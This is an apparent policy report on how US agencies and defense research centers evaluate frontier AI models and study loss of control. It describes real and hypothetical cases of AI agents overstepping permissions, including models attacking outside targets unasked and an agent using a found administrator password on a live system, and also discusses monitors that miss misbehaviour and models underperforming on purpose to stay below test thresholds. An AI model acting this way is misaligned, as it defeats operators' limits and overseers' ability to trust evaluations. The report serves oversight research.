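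Nobody designed these scenarios to provoke misconduct, so they are strong evidence against the claim that misalignment appears only in contrived experiments, but they don't show that it is common. The models were told to hack something and ran without their usual safeguards, and Anthropic considers the behavior unlikely in ordinary use. A search of about 481 million transcripts, most of which showed no sign of internet access, found no other case as serious. The models stuck to their assigned tasks and didn't hide what they had done.

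Anthropic also believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents, which supports the skeptics who want better security first. But isolation isn't always an option, because operators may connect an agent to the internet on purpose, as in the UK test, and many military agents will need real access to be useful.

The incidents are also relevant to Apollo's plan to monitor models continuously. Anthropic found that monitors that read a model's reasoning afterward would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the reasoning led them to treat the targets as simulated. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught the same behavior. An agency that adopts the insider approach should therefore give more weight to a model's actions than to its explanations of them.

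### One agent, six questions

Suppose the Army depot has another agent that maintains its logistics software. A fault is blocking orders, and the agent has until morning to fix it. It has permission to edit a test copy, where its repair works, but not the live system. It finds an administrator's password in an old file, uses it to install the repair on the live system, and reports that the task is complete. The orders go through, but the agent has exceeded its permissions without any enemy involvement or component failure.

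The table lists each organization's likely question, inferred from its public work. Lincoln Laboratory's row is the least certain because little of its work on AI agents was found.

| Organization | Question it would probably ask | What it might miss |
|---|---|---|
| IDA | What evidence would justify trusting the agent to stay within its permissions? | The agent may respect its permissions only when it recognizes a test |
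| Lincoln Laboratory | Does the agent still work correctly if its inputs change or someone tampers with them? | Nobody tampered with anything, and a robust agent might take the password every time |
| SEI | What weakness exposed the password, and who else could exploit it? | Why the agent went looking for a way around its limits |
| CNA | Where could a person have caught the mistake, and could it affect a military operation? | The agent's behavior may come from a learned goal and not a malfunction |
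| RAND | Who needs to know, who can shut the agent down, and what happens if it spreads? | How often agents do this, and incidents too small to look like emergencies |
| Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo | Would the agent misuse its access again, and would the controls stop it? | Whether the repair was any good, and whether the depot had set sensible permissions |

The SEI's question leads to the quickest fix, which is to change the password and delete the old file. But an agent that searches for passwords may find another one. Before switching the agent back on, the depot's commander would want to know how often it exceeds its permissions when it doesn't suspect a test. Apollo's methods come closest to measuring that, and IDA's statisticians could work out how much the trials had proved.

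## Who evaluates frontier models for the US government

Federal agencies test frontier models mostly to find out what a model could do for a hacker or a weapon maker, not whether it stays within its permissions. President Trump set up the main testing process on June 2, 2026, in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026).

### How the executive order works

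The order gave the agencies 60 days to design a process with these steps:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop classified benchmarks of AI models' advanced cyber capabilities, and a threshold on them.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on crosses that threshold.
3. The NSA director decides, after consulting CISA and White House officials. A model that crosses the threshold is a "covered frontier model".
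4. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early, partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public might wait much longer. Every step is voluntary for the developer, and the order states that it doesn't authorize mandatory licensing.

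Cyber ability alone determines whether a model is covered, so a highly skilled hacking model would be covered even if it always obeyed its operators, while a less skilled one that ignored orders to stop would not. This criterion is still somewhat relevant to loss of control, because an agent that is good at finding software flaws is harder to contain. But ability and inclination require different tests. Testers measure ability by asking the model to break into a system and seeing how far it gets. They measure inclination by giving it an ordinary task and seeing whether it breaks into something nobody mentioned.

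### What the government has done since June

The White House said the framework was complete by the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House planned to show the details only to participating companies. The text was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) said that outsiders didn't know, among other things, which models it covers. The NSA has taken a key role in the testing, but its deputy director did not say which companies take part, according to DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).

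Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump’s New AI Executive Order* objects to the classified benchmarks and to an intelligence agency making the final decision. There is a reasonable case for keeping the test questions secret, since a published test could show attackers which skills the government worries about, and developers could train their models to do well or badly on it. The case for keeping the program's rules secret is much weaker.

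There is also dispute over how voluntary the program is in practice. On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration cleared a broad launch in July. Conner recounts these events in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and concludes that the program is voluntary "in name only". The center often criticizes the administration, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same conclusion in June.

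None of the four centers has a known role in this process, and the order doesn't mention FFRDCs. IDA's Center for Communications and Computing is the most likely participant because the NSA sponsors it. If it were helping to write the benchmarks, the public would probably never hear about it. The FLARE-AI reporting platform may link the SEI to a different part of the order, the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.

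### What the Commerce Department tests

The Commerce Department has its own testing center at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. After the federal government replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", the center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but it still tests the same kind of models. Some experts consider the change in terminology more aspirational than accurate, according to *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026).

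CAISSI leads the government's unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may threaten national security. It concentrates on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It tests American models under voluntary agreements with their developers. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). It also assesses foreign models, including China's DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 in 2026. An agreement with the General Services Administration brings its evaluations into federal purchasing.

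NIST's draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is open for comment until February 2027. Uplift is the extra ability, for instance to make a weapon, that a person gains from using a model. Like the executive order's benchmarks, it measures what a model makes possible.

CAISI looks for hidden misbehavior, but its mission statement covers this only in adversaries' systems, which might contain backdoors or "other covert, malicious behavior". It doesn't cover similar behavior that an American model might learn by accident during training. CAISI's research may be broader than the statement suggests, because the center has also published a research post titled "Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations", a topic closer to misalignment.

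CAISI coordinates with the Department of Defense on evaluations, but it lists no FFRDC in its public description of its partners. The center's position is uncertain. The White House issued a directive limiting it in June 2026, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

### An official definition with no adversary

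The government moved much closer to the concerns of alignment researchers in October 2026, when CAISSI, CISA and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), voluntary guidance for organizations that train or test highly capable agents. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an adversary directed, and that compromise the limits the operator set on the task or the measures that keep humans in charge.

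Under this definition, an agent that obeys instructions hidden in an invoice has not caused a control incident, because an adversary told it what to do. The agent that used an old administrator's password to finish its repair probably has, if the action counts as significant. The definition is much broader than the International AI Safety Report's because it doesn't require operators to lose the ability to stop the agent.

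| Case | Could it be a covered frontier model under the order? | Is it a control incident under the guidance? |
|---|---|---|
| Expert hacking model that always obeys its operator | Yes | No |
| Mediocre hacker that uses a forbidden password to finish a job | No | Yes, if significant |
| Agent that follows an enemy's hidden instructions | Only if its cyber ability is high enough | No |
| Expert hacker that attacks an outside company during a test, unasked | Yes | Yes |

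NIST, NSA and CISA also distinguish control incidents from cybersecurity incidents. A cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or its data, whereas in a control incident the AI system is the source of the harm, which may have nothing to do with hacking. Their examples include unauthorized financial transactions, which the purchasing agent could make without tampering with any code, and the unauthorized movement of physical machinery.

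The advice consists of ten practices, from preparation to reporting. Organizations should give agents only the access they need and expect them to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. They should restrict any channel through which someone or something could copy the model, build ways to stop an agent's activity quickly, and rehearse for incidents, as RAND also recommended. The advice leaves a scale for the severity of incidents to future work.

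The NSA (2026) describes control incidents more narrowly in its press release for the guidance. Its three examples are unsanctioned network activity, data theft and the compromise of computer systems, and it describes the incidents as having "real-world impacts", whereas the guidance also counts incidents that affect nobody outside the organization. The NSA calls the guidance particularly crucial for people who protect national security systems in the Department of War. But nobody has to follow the guidance, and it doesn't make a model's tendency to cause control incidents a reason to test the model under the executive order.

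### Research and longer-term planning at the Pentagon

AI Forge, a 2026 program at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), is closer to alignment research than the executive order is. It covers interpretability, robustness and control (containing even a misaligned model). CNAS recommended that DARPA fund this kind of work. The research could produce tests that current evaluations lack, but buyers won't learn from it whether a particular model is safe to connect to a logistics system next month. It is unclear whether any of the four centers takes part.

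The other effort is the AI Futures Steering Committee, which Congress told the Pentagon to set up by April 1, 2026, in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026. The committee is to prepare policy for AI more advanced than today's, including artificial general intelligence. Its mandate covers how the department should evaluate, adopt and govern such systems and reduce their risks. Its report to Congress is due by January 31, 2027. It is unclear how much the committee has done so far, or whether the 2027 act will extend its work. It would be a natural customer for an IDA or CNA study of loss of control.

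### The proposal to make FFRDCs the assessors

Mingyan Liu has proposed giving three of the four organizations a direct part in the executive order's process. In a memo in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Liu objects that the NSA helps write the benchmarks and then decides which models cross the threshold, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. A mistake would either delay a harmless model and waste the government's time or allow a dangerous model to be released without safeguards. Liu also worries that developers will stay away from a program whose tests they can't examine.

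The memo suggests MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, which is another Pentagon FFRDC, along with IDA's Center for Communications and Computing, Lincoln Laboratory and the SEI. They have cleared staff and secure facilities, and because their sponsors fund them, they don't depend on money from the companies whose models they would test. The procedure has five steps:

1. The agencies named in the order write the classified benchmarks, as they do now.
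2. A developer volunteers a model. The Pentagon assigns the work to a suitable FFRDC, and the developer gives that center access.
3. The center tests the model in an isolated environment and keeps full logs. The tests might cover finding and exploiting security weaknesses, and whether the model's safeguards survive repeated attempts to get around them.
4. The center sends its sponsor a classified report that rates the model on each standard as "exceeds threshold", "undetermined" or "does not exceed threshold".
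5. The NSA director reads the report and makes the decision.

Liu estimates the cost at $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that. The $75 million figure is almost half of what the SEI spent on R&D in fiscal year 2025, although several centers would share the money. The work would take 38 to 58 staff-years a year, less than 1 percent of the 6,053 that Congress allows the Pentagon's FFRDCs. Liu calls the staffing figure "very general and hypothetical", because the Pentagon doesn't publish how it divides staff-years among the centers. If the full program is too expensive, the Pentagon could try a smaller one for a year.

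### How independent the assessors would be

The best supported of Liu's premises is that the centers are independent of developers. The acquisition rules keep FFRDCs out of the commercial market, so a center gains nothing when a model passes or fails. However, SEI staff co-wrote their 2024 white paper on cyber evaluations with OpenAI.

The FFRDCs may not be fully independent of the government. Under the proposal, IDA's Center for Communications and Computing could be checking the work of the NSA, its sponsor. Lincoln Laboratory and the SEI answer to the Office of the Secretary, which gives them more distance from the NSA, but both that office and the NSA are part of the Pentagon. Liu concedes that FFRDCs "are not perfectly insulated" but argues that they would improve on a system in which one agency sets the standard and applies it.

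That is probably right about the testing itself. An NSA director who overruled a written finding would have to do so on the record, even if that record was classified. But the centers would test models against benchmarks they didn't write, and if those benchmarks leave out an important skill, even an honest assessor will miss it. Liu compares the plan to FedRAMP, the federal program in which outside assessors examine cloud services and officials make the final decision. But FedRAMP's requirements are public, so companies and researchers can dispute them.

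Liu's worry about participation also became outdated quickly. Companies have watched the government restrict two of Anthropic's models, which gives them a strong reason to take part, even if the tests are opaque. An outside assessor would matter more to them as protection against arbitrary treatment than as an incentive to volunteer.

### Whether they would test for the right thing

The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* introduces its fellowship program by citing the incidents of summer 2026, including a break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents. Liu's tests would partly address that danger, since they would show whether a model could carry out such an attack, but not whether it would attempt one unasked.

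The centers' experience, such as the SEI's work on how to measure cyber capability, fits the narrower job. Liu's example is a cybersecurity certification program for defense contractors that the SEI helped design. The program suggests that the centers could write standards and train assessors, but it is little evidence that they could test a new AI model within weeks.

Even a test that measures only cyber ability can fail if the testers ignore misalignment, because a model could deliberately underperform and score below the threshold. The government would then have no reason to examine it again. Assessors would need ways to detect this, such as retraining a copy of the model to do its best and checking whether its score jumps. That requires more access than a chat window provides, and the order leaves the extent of access to the voluntary framework.

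### What an extra assessor would do to the schedule

Liu accepts that the plan would need extra time for coordination but thinks the added credibility is worth it. The order gives the government up to 30 days with a model. If the Pentagon took a week to assign the work and the center took another week to write its report, testers would have about 16 days to test the model. A standing agreement with each center, signed before any model arrived, would avoid most of the delay in assigning the work.

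Annual totals understate how tight staffing is when several models need testing at once. The Federation of American Scientists memo allots 20 to 30 staff-years for 15 to 30 evaluations, or roughly one staff-year each. Completing an evaluation in 30 days would take about 12 people, so a team of 25 could handle two models at a time. If three companies submitted models in the same month, one would have to wait or accept a less thorough test.

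Liu rejects CAISI as the assessor because its budget is small and the order keeps authority with national security agencies. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* instead proposes building up the Commerce Department with a new FFRDC to develop the science of evaluating models and identify security risks. The new center's sponsor would only advise on the NSA's decision, so the center could criticize the benchmarks more freely than a Pentagon center could. But it doesn't exist yet, and the existing centers could start sooner.

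The Pentagon could also ask the existing centers to run a test that Liu doesn't propose. While a center had a model in its secure environment, it could give the model ordinary tasks and access to a forbidden password, then count how often the model used the password. IDA's test statisticians could help interpret the counts, but they work at its Systems and Analyses Center, which isn't on Liu's list.

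## Why the defense centers publish less on these risks

RAND runs defense FFRDCs under the same rules as IDA, CNA, Lincoln Laboratory and the SEI. It has published a good deal on loss of control, but none of that work is known to come from its defense FFRDCs. An explanation therefore has to account both for why the other four centers have published little on these risks and for why RAND's work seems to come from elsewhere in the organization. Six explanations are plausible, and several could be true at once.

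### Sponsors choose the questions

Perhaps the centers study what their sponsors ask about, and no sponsor has asked how an AI agent might escape control. The first part of this explanation is easy to check because many reports name the office that commissioned them. RAND's *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (2020) came from the National Defense Research Institute, one of RAND's defense FFRDCs. The Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center sponsored it, and the researchers took their three questions from legislation. To answer them, they interviewed experts in government, universities and companies and reviewed the Pentagon's AI investments.

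The four centers follow the same pattern where the customer is known. Navy staff sponsored CNA's plan for AI safety, and the Pentagon's research office sponsored Tate's paper on trust. CNA wrote its most detailed study of escalation, on AI in nuclear forces, for the State Department's arms control bureau, which suggests that a center will study different questions for different customers. Searches found no comparable statements for Lincoln Laboratory or the SEI, so the evidence for those two centers is weaker.

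Still, researchers can evidently raise a subject that nobody asked about, at least in passing, though a long study needs funding. Lewis used his Navy report to complain that the Pentagon was neglecting AI safety. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Ilachinski (2020) updated his 2017 survey for CNA and found that academic researchers and the Pentagon disagreed on what AI is. Lincoln Laboratory proposes its own programs every year.

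A commissioned study of loss of control would be a good test of whether the centers lack requests from sponsors or the skills to do the work. If a center delivered the study on a normal schedule with its existing staff, the obstacle was probably the lack of requests. If it had to hire a new team first, it lacked the skills.

### Money that no sponsor has assigned

The centers may lack money that sponsors haven't already tied to a task. They aren't short of money in general, since the four organizations spent about $2.1 billion on R&D in fiscal year 2025. RAND's crisis exercise needed only some analysts, a scenario and four groups of players for two hours each.

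RAND's loss-of-control reports that include funding statements were funded by RAND's own income and by gifts. Philanthropists also supported *Off Target* and IST's survey. Searches found no figure for what donors gave RAND for this work, so a comparison in dollars isn't possible.

RAND still comes close to a natural experiment on the effect of funding. The part that accepts gifts wrote about rogue AI, while none of the 100 titles listed by the division that runs the National Defense Research Institute mentions loss of control. But RAND may have gathered the researchers who already cared about AGI into one division, and donors may then have funded that division because of them. In that case, the researchers' interests would explain the difference more than the funding does.

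A gift would also be awkward for the four centers, because the acquisition rules restrict their work for anyone but their sponsors. RAND didn't face this problem, because its Global and Emerging Risks division isn't an FFRDC.

Lincoln Laboratory could test this explanation against the previous one by giving ten researchers a year to study anything they liked about AI. If some chose to study agents that evade their monitors, then a lack of discretionary funding had been holding them back. If all ten chose to work on better sensors, neither funding nor sponsors would be the main reason the centers publish less on these risks.

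### The January 2026 strategy

Sponsors' priorities may also discourage this research. The Department of War (2026) set out its AI strategy in a memorandum on January 9. Under the heading "Speed Wins", Hegseth told the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect ...".

He didn't define "alignment". The sentence comes in a paragraph about learning speed and cycle times, so he could conceivably have meant agreement among offices. The technical meaning seems more likely, because the document is an AI strategy and the Pentagon's AI office uses the word that way. If he meant that, he conceded that misalignment is a risk and told the department to accept it.

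Other parts of the memorandum leave less room for interpretation:

- Troops should have the latest commercial models within 30 days of public release, and the Pentagon will make this a primary criterion when it buys models.
- Test and evaluation appears in a list of "blockers" to eliminate, alongside contracting and hiring. A monthly board can waive any requirement that isn't in statute.
- Officials must report how fast the strategy's projects deploy AI. Usage and effect on the mission will largely decide which AI efforts keep their funding.
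- Two of the seven leading projects develop AI agents, one for office work and the other for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

An analyst who proposed a slow study of whether agents resist correction would score badly on these measures. The Pentagon's top AI officer also rejected calls to slow AI development as "unilateral disarmament" (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

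However, a memorandum from 2026 can't explain why Lewis dismissed runaway AI in 2018 or why IDA's test library had published no abstract on language models by 2024.

But Congress has also pushed for more scrutiny of the Pentagon's AI. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the bill creating the AI Futures Steering Committee would require it to plan how the Pentagon adopts advanced AI and, as part of that work, to assess whether humans can override it. The same act requires a standard framework for assessing the AI models the Pentagon already uses, according to Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, although many of its nearly two dozen AI provisions aim to speed up adoption. In June 2026 the House Rules Committee (2026) received an amendment about the risks of advanced AI at different levels of autonomy. The amendment covers domestic surveillance and weapons that engage targets without meaningful human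 control. It is unclear whether the House adopted it.

If the strategy is suppressing research on these risks, the centers should do less of it for Pentagon offices than for civilian departments from 2026 onward. A general lack of skill or interest would affect their work for both.

### The cuts at the testing office

The Pentagon's weapons testing office, formally the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), is an IDA customer that had already lost much of its ability to commission research. On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered it to eliminate every function that was redundant or not required by law.

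A defense official told DefenseScoop that the office had 82 civilians before the cuts, slightly fewer than its authorized positions. The numbers below come from *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor.

| | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorized civilian positions | 89 | 30 | 45 |
| Of these, in the cyber assessment program | 10 | 5 | 9 |

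Hegseth also ordered the office to drop most of its contract staff, between 100 and 200 people, and expected the cuts to save about $300 million a year in total. Much of the office's spending had gone to contracts with IDA, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*. CBS News reported that IDA's president, Norton Schwartz, told his staff he had received a notice "terminating all IDA tasks" for the office.

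At least some of the support later resumed. Hegseth had allowed the office's director to request more money after 60 days, and GAO described IDA in June 2026 as a current provider of analysis. But GAO also found that a work stoppage on a support contract had disrupted access to test data for about two months. IDA manages the office's repository of that data. Some of the remaining officials told the auditors that they now oversaw more programs, or programs outside their expertise, which raised the risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortfalls.

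The office also cut the number of programs it oversees from 265 to 173 in a year. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) attributes the shorter list to a review that removed some programs and merged others, so staffing may not be the only reason. The office plans to work with FFRDCs on better testing, including for AI. It has also completed a report to the Senate on testing whether AI systems can survive attack, a subject closer to robustness than to loss of control.

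The cuts can't explain why IDA published so little on language models before 2025, but they might help explain why searches found nothing newer. They probably also make future studies less likely, because officials who can barely keep up with testing aircraft have little time to commission research on whether an AI agent obeys a stop order.

### What the JASON advisers concluded in 2017

The centers may instead have inherited their doubts. JASON is a group of independent scientists that advises the government, and in January 2017 it delivered a report on AI that the Pentagon's research office had sponsored. Its argument about general AI ran roughly as follows:

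1. Most AI performs specific tasks. AGI would have general abilities and could pursue long-term goals of its own.
2. Fears of an existential threat come from predictions about AGI, which is a small research area.
3. That area isn't advancing quickly.
4. Weapons that the military calls autonomous only follow complex rules, so they are "not even a small step" toward AGI.

Motherboard's *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity* quotes JASON's view that AGI was "at most a small part of AI's relevance to the DoD mission". JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* accordingly recommended a modest investment in AGI and much more support for AI that helps people do their jobs. The Federation of American Scientists (2017) published a summary that includes this recommendation.

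JASON worried far more about engineering. It said researchers hadn't systematically addressed the "ilities", such as reliability and maintainability. Neural networks were so intricate that people had little intuition for how they would fail, and JASON doubted that ordinary methods of checking software would work on them. It called this a potential roadblock to military use and urged the Pentagon to help create a discipline of AI engineering. IDA's public research on testing looks a lot like a response to that advice.

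Lewis made nearly the same argument about general AI at CNA the next year. The Pentagon told Motherboard that its officials read and carefully consider all of JASON's reports. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists said that the reports don't set policy but are often influential. But many AI researchers held similar views in 2017, so Lewis could have reached his conclusions without JASON. CNA published Ilachinski's first survey in the same month as the JASON report, and he was much less reassuring about whether people could predict and control autonomous systems.

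Skepticism may not explain why the defense centers publish less on these risks, because a researcher can think a disaster is unlikely and still consider it worth studying. Another example is Vermeer at RAND, who doubts that AI will cause human extinction but has analyzed how to stop a rogue AI.

JASON's third premise is now the most outdated. Military staff use general-purpose models at work, and Congress has told the Pentagon to prepare a policy on AGI. JASON itself expected AI's successes to keep moving the boundary between existing AI and AGI. It also looked only at unclassified basic research, mostly through briefings from academics.

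The fourth premise is also incomplete, because JASON divided autonomy into free will and rule-following, and a trained agent may fit neither description. The Army depot's misaligned purchasing agent, for example, has no will of its own and follows no written rule about substituting parts.

If inherited skepticism is the main cause, the incidents of summer 2026 should change what the centers publish even without new requests from their sponsors, because researchers who considered misalignment a distant problem would have less reason to think so.

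### Who has the models and the skills

Companies own the frontier models, and some of the most informative experiments need their cooperation. Anthropic, for example, reran the Mythos 5 incident with altered evidence, which an outsider with only chat access couldn't have done. People who know how to run such experiments can also often work for the companies.

Published research on testing language models has grown quickly, but little of it is about defense. CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* counted 54 benchmarking studies in 2022 and 8,208 in 2025. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a way to score the answers. Only about 2 percent of the studies concerned defense, and most of those covered cyberattacks or biosecurity. CSIS ran a simple search of arXiv, which would have missed anything the centers released elsewhere or kept restricted.

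Some useful experiments, however, need very little access. Chupilkin's test of models' willingness to start a war used only short prompts, and CSIS built its own test of how models respond to international crises. The SEI had enough of a relationship with OpenAI to write a joint paper on cyber evaluations. Lack of access is therefore a weak excuse for not publishing simple experiments. It doesn't excuse a lack of published analysis, since RAND wrote about emergency planning without testing any models.

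The centers could also reasonably believe that loss of control is other agencies' job, because the NSA and the Commerce Department already evaluate frontier models. But those agencies mostly test what a model can do. If the centers leave the subject to them, the government may do little research on whether an agent will exceed its permissions without being asked to.

Access and skills do explain better than the other candidates why RAND and the four centers have all published so few measurements. Giving a center full access to a model would test this. If the center soon began to measure the model's disobedience as well as its hacking ability, that would show that access had been the obstacle. If it measured only what its sponsor requested, the first explanation would be more likely.

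### What secrecy could hide

The research may exist but not be public. The January strategy has a classified annex with additional AI initiatives, and frontier models are being moved onto networks where any test results would be secret. IDA's cryptology center could have studied the subject for years without leaving a public record.

The subject isn't off limits, though. Kilian, Ventura and Bailey wrote openly about the control of advanced AI in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (2022) while they worked at the National Intelligence University, part of the US intelligence community. They included the usual disclaimer that their opinions weren't the government's. If they could publish on control, an analyst at CNA presumably could too.

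Secret programs also tend to publish some of their methods even when they hide their results, as with IDA's F-35 paper on estimating reliability. A large secret program on AI agents would probably produce a few such papers, for instance on how to count disobedience when a model can detect that it is being tested. Searches found no such papers from the four centers. This is decent evidence against a large program at the SEI or in IDA's testing division, but weak evidence about the cryptology center.

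Someone with the right clearance could settle much of this by searching the restricted part of DTIC, the Pentagon's archive of research reports. Even a count of matching titles would help.

### The case that there is nothing to explain

All six explanations rest on the assumption that the centers should have published more. A defender could reply that the government created the centers to meet their sponsors' long-term needs, and that they are doing that job. The military's most pressing need is working equipment, since much of what it has doesn't work.

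In fiscal year 2025, DOT&E had enough evidence to judge whether 11 systems were effective, and found that only four fully were. It also judged whether 13 were suitable, which depends on matters such as reliability, safety and training, and found three fully suitable. Ten of its 28 system reports lacked the data for a full assessment. Any of these failures could lead to soldiers' deaths, even if no AI resists shutdown. IDA statisticians have less time for these systems if they also study loss of control.

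Apollo Research, RAND's gift-funded division and the AI companies already study misalignment outside government, and most of them know more about it than a naval analyst does. A defense center that copied their work would add little and could face complaints about mission creep.

Some critics go further and say that talk of existential risk does harm. According to *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), AI technologists have used a supposed arms race and speculative existential risks to discard established safety thresholds. On this view, a center that insists on ordinary reliability protects the public better than one that worries about superintelligence. The January strategy supports part of the argument, because Hegseth invoked a race when he listed testing among the blockers. But he never mentioned existential risk, so the pressure on testing standards evidently doesn't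 depend on it.

This argument defends the centers' record well up to about 2024. CNA saved lives by studying why troops shot the wrong people, and nothing it could have written in 2018 about loss of control over AI would have done as much good. But the argument depends on the centers working on the systems the military is fielding, and those systems have changed.

### The models and agents the military now uses

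When the second Trump administration began, about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI, mostly through models that military laboratories had put together. The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, its platform for commercial models, in December 2025. By September 2026, 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the platform, and about half a million used it nearly every day, according to a senior official's conference remarks reported in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026). Graham gives a higher figure, which suggests that officials count users in different ways.

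| Date | Use of general-purpose AI at the Pentagon |
|---|---|
| Early 2025 | About 80,000 users of generative AI |
| December 2025 | GenAI.mil launches |
| Mid-April 2026 | More than 103,000 agents built in under five weeks, with 1.1 million sessions |
| August 2026 | Grok and ChatGPT join Google's Gemini on the platform |
| September 2026 | 1.7 million users to date (Harper), or over 2 million in one week (Graham) |

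The agents matter most for loss of control. In spring 2026 the Pentagon gave its staff a Google tool for building them. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* says the tool requires no coding experience and produces agents that can carry out tasks in several steps. Breaking Defense (2026) reported about 180,000 sessions (one person using one agent once) a week by mid-April. The total of 1.1 million sessions implies an average of more than 220,000 a week since the launch, so early interest may already have faded.

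Most of these agents probably can't do much damage. The department's examples include writing after-action reports and turning images into memos, and a bad memo can be discarded. But at this scale, even rare behavior would occur regularly. If agents exceeded their users' instructions in a way that mattered in a hypothetical one of every 10,000 sessions, the Pentagon would have about 18 such cases a week. I found no public figure for the actual rate.

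The stakes will also rise as officials carry out plans to put frontier models on the secret and top-secret networks and into special access programs, which protect some of the military's most sensitive work. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said at the same conference that the spread of AI into everything "scares me", according to Harper, but his main worry was a shortage of computing power.

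The argument used to defend the centers, that they should study what the military is fielding, is now a reason for them to study agents, including whether those agents stay within their permissions. It may be too early to expect published studies, because research takes time. CNA finished its work on AI in nuclear forces in early 2022 and published it in 2023. A similar study that began when GenAI.mil launched might not appear until 2027.

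### How the explanations rank

The ranking below reflects how well each explanation fits both the four centers and RAND.

| Rank | Explanation | Fit with the four centers | Fit with RAND |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sponsors choose the questions | Good, with the clearest evidence at IDA and CNA | Good: no loss-of-control report is known to come from its defense FFRDCs |
| 2 | Money without a task attached | Good, though nobody has tested what they would do with it | Good: gifts helped pay for its work on rogue AI |
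| 3 | Access, skills and division of labor | Explains missing experiments better than missing analysis | The same: RAND has published analysis but no experiments |
| 4 | Inherited skepticism | Good for CNA's early reports, weaker elsewhere | Poor: its skeptics studied the subject anyway |
| 5 | Secrecy | Plausible for IDA's cryptology center and Lincoln Laboratory, less so for CNA and the SEI | Poor: it also has access to sensitive data, and published |
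| 6 | The January 2026 strategy | Poor: most of the gap is older | Poor: it kept publishing in 2026 |

The top two explanations are hard to separate because gifts matter mainly when sponsors control the rest of the money. The first ranks higher because it also fits CNA's nuclear study, which no donor is known to have funded. The ranking is least certain for Lincoln Laboratory, because so little of its record is documented that secrecy could easily rank higher there.

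The strategy ranks last as an explanation of what the centers have already published, but it may matter more for their future work. If sponsors choose the research questions, their priorities in 2026 will shape what the centers publish in 2027 and 2028, and Hegseth has told sponsors to prioritize speed.
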